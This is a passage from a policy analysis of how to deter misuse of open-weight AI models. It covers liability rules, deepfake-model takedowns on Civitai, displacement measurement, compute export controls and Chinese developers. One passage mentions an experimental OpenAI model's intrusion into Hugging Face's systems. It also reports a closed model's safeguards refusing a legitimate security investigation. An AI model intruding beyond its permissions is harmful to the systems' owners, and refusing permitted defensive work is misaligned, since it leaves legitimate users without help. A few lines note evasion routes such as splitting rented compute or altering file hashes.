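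A victim who can't identify any of these parties in the EU can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable. The same rule covers an online marketplace if it presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was the supplier. A repository that clearly shows the uploader's name and only offers free downloads would probably not meet that test.

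The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a fine-tuned model as a hobby should be exempt. If a company builds the student's model into a paid app, the company, not the student, is liable for defects that come from the model. Moonshot would have trouble using the exception for a future model released on K3's terms, because it sells access to its models and its licence restricts commercial use. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the modified version, which could make a commercial fine-tuner liable.

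A criminal's part in causing the damage doesn't reduce the liability of a company whose defective product also contributed. The victim still has to show a defect. The directive covers only individuals' losses from death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss or corruption of data not used for work at all, so a business that loses money in a cyberattack couldn't claim under it. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so the colleague in the image-abuse case might have a claim if the pictures made them ill.

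The one-month rule is the directive's most useful idea for an AI supply chain because it gives distributors a reason to know who their suppliers are and lets them escape liability by naming them. It also makes Kraakman's condition about cost easier to satisfy, since keeping a supplier's name and address costs much less than testing every model.

### What the search for reachable parties costs

Under the directive, a blameless importer can have to pay for a foreign developer's mistake. The importer can try to recover the money from the developer, but if that were easy, the victim could have claimed from the developer directly. European companies that use foreign models will have to insure against this risk, demand guarantees from suppliers or choose other models. This cost may be acceptable when the payment compensates a victim, but it is harder to defend when the payment is a punishment.

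Punishing reachable parties also gives culpable ones a reason to stay out of reach. Suppose two fine-tuners publish equally risky models. One uses its company name, posts its test results and lists a contact address, so it faces a 10% chance of a $1 million penalty. The other uses a pseudonym and faces almost no chance of a penalty. The first could save an expected $100,000 by hiding too, but users would then lose its test results and any way to report a flaw. A deterrer can reduce this incentive by requiring repositories to verify uploaders privately, or by reducing penalties for identifiable developers who report problems early. Verification could harm honest researchers who need anonymity to criticise a powerful company or government.

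Measures against Chinese models could also take useful tools from people who defend computer systems. In July 2026, Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's experimental model using Z.ai's GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that it ran on its own machines. It turned to GLM 5.2 because a closed American model's safeguards had treated the investigation as a request for help with hacking.

This is one incident, and Hugging Face might have managed without a Chinese model. It might have used an American open-weight model, or the maker of the closed model could have arranged special access for trusted investigators. But a ban would have stopped Hugging Face, which has American offices and lawyers, from using GLM 5.2, while an intruder abroad could have kept using it. A government that restricts such models could exempt security teams, but it would have to do so in advance, because a company can't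 wait for a licence while someone is inside its network.

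## What happens when hosts and fine-tuners are punished

A repository threatened with a large fine will usually remove the harmful file. That helps victims only if some of the people who wanted the file give up. The others may find a copy on another site, get one from a friend or train a replacement. A deterrer who looks only at the punished repository won't see them do so.

### How to measure displacement

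Displacement is the part of a suppressed activity that resumes through another party, place or method. The displacement rate, d, expresses it as a share:

d = activity that reappears elsewhere ÷ activity suppressed

Suppose a repository removes a group of abuse models that people were downloading 10,000 times a week. Downloads of similar models on three rival sites then rise from 4,000 a week to 11,000. If the rivals would have grown to 5,000 anyway (the *baseline*), only 6,000 of the 10,000 weekly downloads have moved, a displacement rate of 0.6. The removal has therefore ended at most 4,000 downloads a week.

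It may have ended fewer, because some users may have moved to a private chat group that nobody was watching. If the group accounts for 2,000 downloads, the true rate is 0.8. The timing of the count also matters, since a count after one week may miss people who are still looking for a new site, while one during a burst of publicity may include people who soon lose interest. The rate can exceed 1 if the publicity attracts new users.

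The deterrer also has to decide whether to count copies of models or use of them. If a volunteer copies 1,000 deleted models to a new site, perhaps nobody will use them.

MrDeepFakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed in early May 2025 after a service provider dropped it. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three other sites over 48 weeks spanning these events. To estimate the deepfake activity each site would have had without the events, they used a synthetic control, a weighted combination of the site's other kinds of pornography that matched its earlier deepfake trend. After the events, deepfake activity stayed at or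 above this estimate on all three sites, and the increases lasted.

This is good evidence that the closure and the new law did not reduce deepfake posting on those sites, but weaker evidence that users moved there from MrDeepFakes. On one site the increase began before either event. Better image generators could also have increased deepfakes without affecting other pornography, and the method would have counted that growth as part of the effect. The results also cannot give a value for d, because the researchers did not measure how much activity ended when MrDeepFakes closed.

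### Civitai and its suppliers

The best-documented case involving open-weight models is Civitai, a site that hosts image models and generates images for its users. Many of its models are LoRAs, small files that adapt a base model to a particular style or person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity" by December 2024, with almost 15 million downloads in total. One depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of 2,083 deepfake models the researchers labelled by hand on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

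A fine-tuner could make such a model in about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer, using as few as 20 pictures. Civitai prohibited suggestive images of real people on its own pages but didn't clearly prohibit models that could produce them elsewhere. It also let users offer rewards for new models. *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People*, from the technology news site 404 Media, describes one request for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online.

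Civitai's suppliers put pressure on it at two points. The first was image generation on the site, for which OctoML supplied the computing power. Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider* describes how OctoML cut ties in December 2023, days after 404 Media reported that people were using the service to make images that "could be categorized as child pornography". Losing OctoML did not stop the spread of models depicting real people. Users uploaded almost 2,400 new ones in December 2024, the highest monthly figure Hawkins and colleagues recorded. People did not need OctoML's computing power to download a model and run it at home.

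Payment companies had more influence. In April 2025, Civitai responded to their demands by banning several kinds of extreme content. It also stopped creators from earning money from depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor cut it off anyway, and card payments were due to stop on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

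Civitai then banned models of real people altogether. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai cited both payment companies and new laws, so the ban can't be attributed to the payment companies alone. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after losing its card processor.

### Where the deleted models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to a count by University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic. It gave uploaders a short time to prepare, and users organised an archive on the chat service Discord. Hundreds of people joined, and some shared software for copying models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 of the deleted models reappeared there under bland names such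 as "Test model". Users could find a model through a separate website by entering its original name, old address or hash, a digital fingerprint of the file.

These figures suggest that roughly 10% of the deleted files survived on Hugging Face, but they don't show that d was 0.1. The reporter may have missed copies there and didn't count copies elsewhere, and the figures give a model that nobody used the same weight as one with thousands of downloads. In late 2024, Hawkins and colleagues found 197 deepfake models on Hugging Face, which provides a rough baseline. The increase since then is large, although the counts aren't directly comparable because the earlier one included only models that belonged to two families and had at least ten downloads a month.

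A broader survey, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), searched eight repositories and indexes for image models advertised for uses that the major hosts prohibit or restrict. It found 23,947 listings, mostly for pornography or copyrighted characters, with 935 for real people. Of these listings, 8,318 were on CivArchive, an index that links to models stored on other sites. Civitai had removed the originals for 997 (12%) of the CivArchive listings, but people could still get the models through CivArchive.

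That 12% is a share of all the models CivArchive lists, including many that nobody ever removed, so it is not a displacement rate. To calculate what share of the removed models survived, a researcher would need to divide by the number that Civitai removed. If CivArchive stopped listing models that are still on Civitai, the 12% would rise even though no additional model had survived.

The same survey shows why copying models to another site should be counted separately from moving there. CivArchive added many Civitai models on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Yet the number of new Civitai models for prohibited or restricted uses barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Users seem to have backed up their files while continuing to publish on Civitai. These figures provide little evidence about the effect of the ban on models of real people, because they cover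 all prohibited or restricted uses and most of May came before the ban.

Two studies of the anonymous forum 4chan add some evidence about use. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined a model-sharing site that people use to make sexual images of others. It found that 63% of the models there had disappeared from their original host at least once but remained available through other links. A site that preserves deleted models will have many of them, so this doesn't mean 63% of all deleted models survive. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in 4chan users sharing such tools in July and August 2025. It suggests that Civitai's removals may have caused the rise, but the connection is uncertain because the removals came two months earlier.

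Many Civitai users moved to a rival, Tensor.Art, but payment companies pressured that site too, and in July 2025 it announced its own restrictions on depicting celebrities. Payment companies can follow an activity from one business to the next, but they have much less power over volunteers who share files for free.

### Whether to pursue the fine-tuners instead

Deleting a model doesn't stop its maker from uploading it elsewhere or making another. Pursuing the makers might therefore be a better deterrent, especially since a few of them produce many models. The celebrity models on Civitai came from 2,804 accounts. One account uploaded 975 of them, while about half uploaded only one each.

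Stopping the most productive uploader would have prevented many new models, but the existing 975 would have remained in circulation. Other people could also have easily replaced that person's future work, because each model takes little time and data. The displacement rate would depend on how many of them were willing to do it and how many the first uploader's punishment would deter.

Fine-tuners who sell their work are easier to threaten. Wang and colleagues traced 668 listings on three sites to one operation that offered custom models, mainly of pornographic or copyrighted characters. It had a price list and a public record of 914 completed orders. A business like this has income to lose. It also needs a payment account and a way for customers to contact it, either of which could help investigators identify the owner.

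Many makers of celebrity models had little income to lose. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that tips for these models on Civitai totaled about $1,500. Some makers may have earned more from private orders, but cutting off payments won't deter someone who does the work as a hobby.

A hobbyist who fears punishment may stop publishing models openly and share them privately instead. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who make and share image models and who weren't selected for suspected abuse. The creators' sense of responsibility came more from their communities than from the platforms' formal rules, and 12 of the 19 already shared models on private Discord servers. Kang and colleagues recruited partly through Discord, so the proportion among all such creators is probably lower. An enforcer who monitors only public repositories would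 mistake a move to a private server for an end to the activity.

### Better measurements from other crackdowns

Spam email is a useful comparison because it also depends on a chain of suppliers. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010. They visited the advertised shops, which sold drugs, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software, and placed more than 100 orders. For 76 purchases, they identified the bank that received the money. Only 13 banks were involved, and three of them handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods.

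Levchenko and colleagues looked at how hard each supplier was to replace as well as how many spammers used it. One company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses in the spam, but spammers could easily switch to another company and buy new addresses for less than a dollar each. To replace a bank, they had to find one of the few willing to take such customers, pay setup fees, and wait days to be vetted. The researchers therefore expected action against banks to do the most damage, though they modelled this and did not test it.

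Civitai's history fits their prediction fairly well. It kept growing as a source of celebrity models after losing OctoML, but changed its rules under pressure from payment companies.

Takedowns of services that sell denial-of-service attacks are a real-world test of closing hosts. These services, called booters, charge as little as a few dollars a month to flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. The FBI took down 15 booter websites in December 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) measured traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers and found only a temporary fall in attacks. One booter quickly reopened at a new address.

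Police tried again on a larger scale, seizing the websites of 48 booters in December 2022, about half of those then operating, and 11 more in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 of the first 48 returned, typically within a day, and all 11 of the second group returned, typically within two days. The reopened sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals, so the operation would have looked like a success if measured by visits.

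Vu and colleagues also counted the attacks themselves, using two networks of decoy machines, a security company's alerts and the booters' own published totals. Attacks fell by 20% to 40% after the first seizures but recovered within about six weeks. The second seizures had no clear effect. Attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, so the seizures may have caused only part of the first fall.

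Counting attacks avoids the problem of finding every rival outlet. If the total is available, the deterrer can calculate:

d = 1 − (fall in total activity ÷ activity suppressed)

Suppose a seizure closes booters responsible for 50 of every 100 attacks, and the total falls from 100 to 70. Then d is 1 − 30/50, or 0.4. If the total later returns to 100 and nothing else has changed, d has risen to 1. Nobody can calculate d for image abuse on private computers, because the images can't be counted.

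The booter crackdown drove some operators out. Police arrested six people in the United States and one in Britain during the first wave, and 23 of the 48 booters never returned. Two operators said they were giving up, and offered their source code for sale or looked for other work. But new, smaller booters opened, and the two largest, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. A crackdown can frighten the people it catches, and some of their competitors, without reducing total attacks for long.

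Tornado Cash is closer to an open-weight model because its developers had made it impossible to alter or switch off. The program runs on Ethereum, a public record of cryptocurrency transactions, and pools users' deposits so that outsiders can't easily tell whose money is whose. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion.

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared activity on Tornado Cash before and after the sanctions, up to December 2023. Average weekly transactions fell by 72%, and weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307. Tornado Cash's main websites had gone offline, and some cryptocurrency exchanges had blocked transactions with it. Even so, the total deposited rose above its earlier average in every pool studied except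 the one for the largest deposits. The program could therefore still hide the source of money, though less well than before because fewer people were using it.

The 72% fall doesn't mean that d was 0.28, because some users may have switched to other ways of hiding money. Brownworth and colleagues did not track those users.

After a court upheld the sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2023, some large block builders (the companies and individuals that assemble Ethereum transactions into blocks) stopped including its transactions. Two builders that continued then produced more than half of the blocks containing them. A clear legal rule seems to have changed the behaviour of several intermediaries, but Tornado Cash kept running because a few others still handled its transactions. An abuse model can survive in the same way if one repository in a hundred keeps it.

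### What predicts high displacement

The cases suggest asking what users would need in order to replace whatever the deterrer takes away. The ratings below are judgments based on these cases, because none of the Civitai studies measured d.

| What the deterrer removes | What replacing it takes | Likely displacement |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of a model file | Another copy and somewhere to store it | Very high once several people have saved it |
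| A public page where people find the model | A new page, and a way to tell users about it | High for committed users, lower for casual ones |
| Access through an inference host | Another host, or a suitable computer and some skill | High for skilled users, lower for others |
| A fine-tuner who makes models of named people | About 20 pictures, 15 minutes and someone willing | High where many people have the skill and the motive |
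| Card payments to a commercial host | A new processor, or customers who will use cryptocurrency | Lower for businesses, but free sharing can continue |

Harmful activity can move elsewhere even when it depends on few suppliers. Wang and colleagues found that CivArchive relied on 424 Hugging Face accounts for 3,820 of its model files. Hugging Face could close those accounts quickly, but their owners could open new ones or use another storage service. This makes the accounts more like the spammers' web addresses, which were easy to replace, than their banks. The scarce chips needed for large training runs are harder to replace.

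Inference hosts may be a better target than this comparison suggests. Two companies that run models for customers offered 3,930 of the models Wang and colleagues had identified, and nearly all were on one company's service. If both stopped offering them, a person who can't set up a model at home would have to find another host. Hosts have to pay for computing power and attract customers, which makes it hard for them to stay hidden.

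### What friction still achieves

Even when d is high, punishment can prevent some harm. If removing a model stops 10,000 downloads a week and d is 0.8, total downloads still fall by 2,000 a week. The people who give up are probably casual users, such as curious teenagers, who may not search an archive by hash as a determined abuser would. If casual users cause less harm each, a 20% fall in downloads will prevent less than 20% of the harm.

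The activity that moves can also become more or less harmful. The deterrer can allow for this by adding a weight, w, for the harm of each displaced download compared with an original one:

share of harm prevented = 1 − (d × w)

If d is 0.8, the removal prevents 60% of the harm when w is 0.5, 20% when w is 1, and none when w is 1.25. Civitai let people request the removal of their likeness, while CivArchive publishes no content policy or takedown procedure. A victim may therefore be worse off if a model moves from Civitai to CivArchive, even if fewer people download it there.

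Delay has some value too, but it is easy to overestimate. If a takedown reduces attacks by 30% for six weeks before they return to normal, it prevents about 3.5% of a year's attacks. Repeating the takedown every six weeks might not keep attacks 30% lower, because the second round of booter seizures had no clear effect.

Making models harder to get protects some victims better than others. An archive of celebrity models contains only people whom somebody has already targeted. Abusing someone new with this kind of model requires training one or finding someone who will, so closing the places where people request them could prevent some of that abuse. In the image-abuse case, however, the fine-tuner's model works on any ordinary photograph. Removing most of the copies protects the next victim much less, because one surviving copy is enough to abuse anybody.

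For a model like that, timing matters more than the size of the penalty. *From Celebrities to Anyone* concludes that repositories should focus on keeping harmful models from being published, and Civitai's experience supports this, since users made copies during the notice period. A deterrer could penalise a repository for failing to check new uploads that openly advertise abuse, and require it to remove the worst models without advance notice. Owners of lawful models would need a quick way to appeal, because a host that fears punishment may remove too much.

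Hosts can also make copying less useful by sharing the hashes of models they have removed, as Wang and colleagues recommend, so that each can block exact copies. 404 Media's reporter found the 5,000 models on Hugging Face by looking up the researchers' list of deleted models on the archive's website, and Hugging Face could have done the same. A determined uploader could get around the block, because changing a single byte of a file gives it a new hash. But the block would still stop bulk copying by people who don't take that trouble, and it would take hosts very little work.

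Warnings aimed at users can also be cheap. Vu and colleagues recount how Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while those on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. A similar campaign might deter people searching for "nudify" tools, many of whom may not know they could be breaking the law.

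## What happens when developers and compute providers are punished

Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, and few firms can buy or rent that many. If a penalty stops one of these firms, a replacement may take months to appear. By contrast, users can copy a deleted abuse model in minutes, and another repository can host it the same day. A penalty on the firm still affects only future releases.

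### Which jobs a compute provider can notice

A compute provider can usually see how many chips a customer rents and for how long without examining the customer's data. That is enough to identify some jobs but not others. The table extends the earlier comparison between training the hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model and fine-tuning it for harm, assuming the same chip speed. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

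| Job | Chip-hours | Time on 750 chips | Would its size stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | 12.5 million | 1.9 years | Yes |
| The hospital's medical fine-tune | 17,000 | 22 hours | Probably not |
| The harmful fine-tune | 8 | 40 seconds | No |
| One hacker running the model for 100 million tokens | 28 | 2 minutes | No |
| A host serving a trillion tokens a day | 280,000 for each day of service | 15 days for each day of service | Yes |

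Chips usually run a model less efficiently than they train one, so the figures for the hacker and the host are probably too low. The base developer would need about 5,800 chips to finish training in three months, which a provider could hardly overlook. Threatening to punish compute providers can therefore make them watch for large training runs and large hosts, but it won't help them spot small fine-tunes.

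### The American rule of November 2026

For years, American law stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but let them rent the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had concluded in 2009 that its regulations didn't cover cloud computing and said so again in 2014. The law firm Wiley recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

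BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, narrows the gap. It regulates the movement of chips rather than the renting of computing power. It applies when a data centre outside the United States provides a large amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

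| Who needs a licence | When |
|---|---|
| A company that exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips | If it knows that the chips will go to such a data centre |
| A data centre that starts serving these customers later | Before it supplies more than the threshold |
| A data centre that already served them when BIS published the rule | Within 90 days, or by about 17 February 2027 |

Under export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company ignores facts it has or deliberately avoids learning them. Knowledge in this sense is much easier to prove than the conscious participation that the Supreme Court required in *Taamneh*. A data centre can't protect itself by keeping no records of its customers, as an internet platform sometimes can.

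The threshold is 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance* (TPP), a measure of peak speed:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × length in bits of the numbers used

Counting bits stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it performs more operations on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives rounded figures of 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. A Chinese developer can still rent enough chips to fine-tune a model, but would need almost two years to train the example's base model on them.

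A data centre company can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the rule counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. Five linked sites with 200 H100s each would have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million and need a licence. If a customer instead rented 200 chips from each of five unconnected companies, the sites might all stay below the threshold. This arrangement would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for fine-tuning or serving customers.

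The rule also removes the usual exemption for foreign products containing only a small share of American parts, so an assembler outside the United States can't escape the rule by putting the chips into a foreign-made server. The rule does exempt the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which BIS considers less of a threat to national security.

A separate requirement covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Exporters need a licence even if they know of no Chinese customer. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporters report to BIS. These reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

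An existing data centre that misses the 90-day deadline will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that needs new chips every year but weak for one that plans to use its current chips until they wear out.

### Customer checks and the Remote Access Security Act

The duty to identify who is using the chips has developed gradually. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large models capable of aiding cyberattacks. A year later, the AI Diffusion Rule required some chip buyers to promise not to provide computing power, including through the cloud, to companies outside a list of approved countries, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The government never enforced that rule, and BIS formally repealed it in November 2026. The January 2026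 rule described earlier required customer screening for certain chip exports to China.

The November rule goes further because it covers data centres that don't sell to China but have Chinese tenants. Chip exporters and data centres have to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly, so they must identify the Chinese parent of a Singaporean subsidiary. They don't have to find out whether a customer tests its models for dangerous abilities, so a careful Chinese developer fails the nationality check even though an abusive fine-tuner in France or the United States passes it.

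The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, takes a more direct approach and would extend export-control powers to remote access itself. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported in mid-November that the bill had passed the House. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

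The Act would strengthen the government's position in court. BIS now requires a licence when a data centre changes whom it serves, even if no chip moves, but a data centre could argue that renting out time on a machine doesn't transfer the machine. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". The rule also appears to leave out chips that a Chinese company rents inside the United States, because it covers exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. A law about remote access itself could cover them.

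### The first effects

Moonshot was unusually exposed to the rule because it rents computing power abroad to train its models. Within days of the announcement, it dropped the $150 million Indonesian deal, two people told The Information. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Business Times on 26 November, added that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing abroad.

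Nvidia's B300 chip rented for $7.19 an hour in late 2026. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, several times the threshold. The contract may have covered more, since large customers usually get discounts. The abandoned deal is the clearest sign so far that the rule changed anyone's behaviour, although it doesn't show that Moonshot will end up with less computing power.

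Moonshot has looked for replacements. It had stepped up efforts to rent in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Reuters reporting summarised in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The European search began before BIS announced the rule. On 6 November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described Moonshot's approaches to specialised cloud companies there. Moonshot wanted at least 8,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to a CNBC report cited in *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa* (Dobler, 2026). If these were B200s, the order would be about 24 times the threshold, so a European provider would now need a licence to supply it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* adds that Moonshot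 mainly wanted to run models there but also asked about training.

Smuggling is another possible replacement. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with banned chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Such servers usually hold eight chips, so this deal would supply only 256 chips even if the report is right.

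Chinese chips could replace more of the lost capacity. In July, four months before the rule, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reported that Z.ai had switched on part of a site that used only Chinese chips. The United States had blacklisted Z.ai by then, but the company still released GLM-5.3 a few weeks later. The blacklisting may have slowed Z.ai, but it also gave the company a strong reason to find suppliers that Washington couldn't reach.

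Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, reported that Nvidia told its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Some Asian data centres have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times, and the rent for a B300 fell 7% from $7.72 at the end of October. Lost Chinese demand could explain the fall, but so could new supply. If American companies rent the chips instead, the rule will have moved computing power from Chinese developers to their competitors without reducing total AI training.

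Providers may also turn away more customers than the rule requires. A small data centre might refuse every company with a Chinese parent, even those that want only ten chips, because refusing is cheaper than measuring use and tracing ownership. Anthropic faced a similar difficulty in June, when it couldn't tell foreign users from American ones and disabled two models for everyone.

### Delays with more than one cause

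Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. The rule can explain very little of the delay, because it came into force on 19 November and gives existing data centre services 90 days to get a licence. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models have become harder for other developers to copy.

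The expected delays depend more on the rule. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the same source said the computing restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K4, could slip to about mid-2027, though that forecast assumes a complete loss of overseas computing, which hasn't happened. All of these estimates come from anonymous people, some of whom may want to convince Washington that the rule is working, or investors that the delays aren't the companies' fault.

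Defences against distillation have also shifted copying to other models. Moonshot has begun training on answers from Google's and Meta's models instead, according to a person familiar with the company. Chip restrictions and distillation defences can reinforce each other, because a developer that can't train on a stronger model's answers needs more computing power to reach the same ability.

Z.ai found a partial way around both. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If so, the shortage pushed Z.ai towards a model that also needs less hardware to run, which would help ordinary users as well as criminals with modest computers.

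Delaying a model's release prevents harm only until a rival publishes an equally capable one. A six-month delay to a model that would add $30 million of expected harm a year prevents $15 million of harm if no rival appears, but only $5 million if one appears after two months. The November rule constrains every Chinese developer that rents chips abroad, so fewer rivals can publish a comparable model during the delay than if the United States had punished Moonshot alone.

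### How developers may respond to liability

No court or regulator appears to have imposed a large penalty on a base developer because a stranger misused its published weights. Evidence about how developers respond to legal pressure therefore comes mostly from supply restrictions and regulatory duties. The predictions in the table are inferences from those cases.

| Response | Observed by December 2026 | Predicted if liability increases |
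|---|---|---|
| Later release | Z.ai postponed GLM-5.5, partly because of distillation defences | Developers wait for more tests, or sell access for longer before publishing the weights |
| Closed weights | MiniMax withheld its H3 licence from four jurisdictions but sold access there | More developers keep their strongest models private |
| Relocation | Moonshot sought chips in other countries | Developers move their headquarters or publish through a foreign company |
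| Anonymous release | People have leaked and copied weights anonymously | Some fine-tuners hide, but few leading base developers do |
| Larger foreign share | Chinese models overtook American ones without any such penalty | The Chinese share grows if only American developers are liable |

Some developers already wait briefly between launching a model and publishing its weights, as Moonshot did for 11 days with K3. A longer wait would give software companies time to use the new model to look for flaws in their software before attackers could download the weights, and would be a relatively small burden on the developer.

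Closing the weights is the most obvious way to avoid liability for what downloaders do. But the law can also encourage open release, because the lack of user records that Ramakrishnan noted gives developers a reason to prefer it.

A leading developer is unlikely to release a model anonymously. Hundreds of people may know about a large training run, and developers usually publish models to win customers or prestige, which they can't do without putting their name on the release. Leaks are more likely. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on 4chan after Meta had offered them only to approved researchers.

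A developer's response depends partly on whether taking care lowers the penalty. Suppose publishing a model is worth $20 million to a developer and keeping it private is worth $16 million. Moving abroad to escape the law costs $8 million, testing and filtering cost $2 million, and the expected penalty for a careless release is $6 million.

| Choice | Value if care makes no difference to the penalty | Value if care cuts the expected penalty to $1m |
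|---|---|---|
| Publish without precautions | $14m | $14m |
| Publish after testing and filtering | $12m | $17m |
| Keep the weights private | $16m | $16m |
| Move abroad and publish | $12m | $12m |

The developer keeps the model private if taking care doesn't lower the penalty, but tests, filters and publishes it if care lowers the penalty enough. Someone who punishes to deter harm should prefer that the model stay private only if releasing it would still do more harm than good after those precautions.

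Moving abroad looks unattractive in this example, but a cheaper move or a larger penalty would change that. Under the November rule, moving wouldn't help a Chinese developer unless its ultimate parent company moved too. BIS also tells suppliers to check for Chinese ownership and control.

A penalty can increase the foreign share even if American developers don't move, because users can switch models. If liability had stopped every American open release, the best downloadable model in early December would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro. If something had stopped every Chinese release instead, the best downloadable model would have been at most 84 days further behind on Raschka's index, assuming that the leading American model did not depend on Chinese work.

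## When a government stands behind the developer

A developer backed by a government can survive penalties that would ruin a company without that support. In October 2026, after Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, China's commerce ministry promised to "take all necessary measures" to protect its companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). A deterrer facing such a developer can punish it anyway, target the firms it depends on, or press its government (the home state) to control it.

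### The company or its partners

A home state can soften a penalty by replacing the income or equipment that a developer loses, and it can also retaliate. Suppose sanctions on a developer would prevent $40 million of harm and cost the deterrer's own companies $5 million. If there is a 20% chance that the home state responds by cutting off minerals worth $300 million, the expected cost rises to $65 million, and the sanctions are no longer worthwhile. The American government seems to have used similar reasoning in June, when it delayed blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms.

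In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues for punishing Chinese laboratories that copy American models by fraud. By February, Anthropic had traced more than 3.4 million exchanges with its models to Moonshot, which had allegedly used hundreds of fake accounts. Fedasiuk points out that no court will make Moonshot pay for this. He wants sanctions to deter later copying, but he wants an independent body to check the evidence first, because so far it has come from the alleged victims.

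Partners are often easier to reach than the developer. *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026) describes sanctions that the State Department imposed on 19 October over AI secrets stolen from Google. The targets included a start-up founded by the engineer whom a jury had convicted of the theft, and MiraclePlus, an incubator that had given the start-up seed money in return for a stake. An incubator backs many companies, so the sanctions may lead other investors to ask where a founder's technology came from. But these partners were also Chinese, and Beijing defended them the next day.

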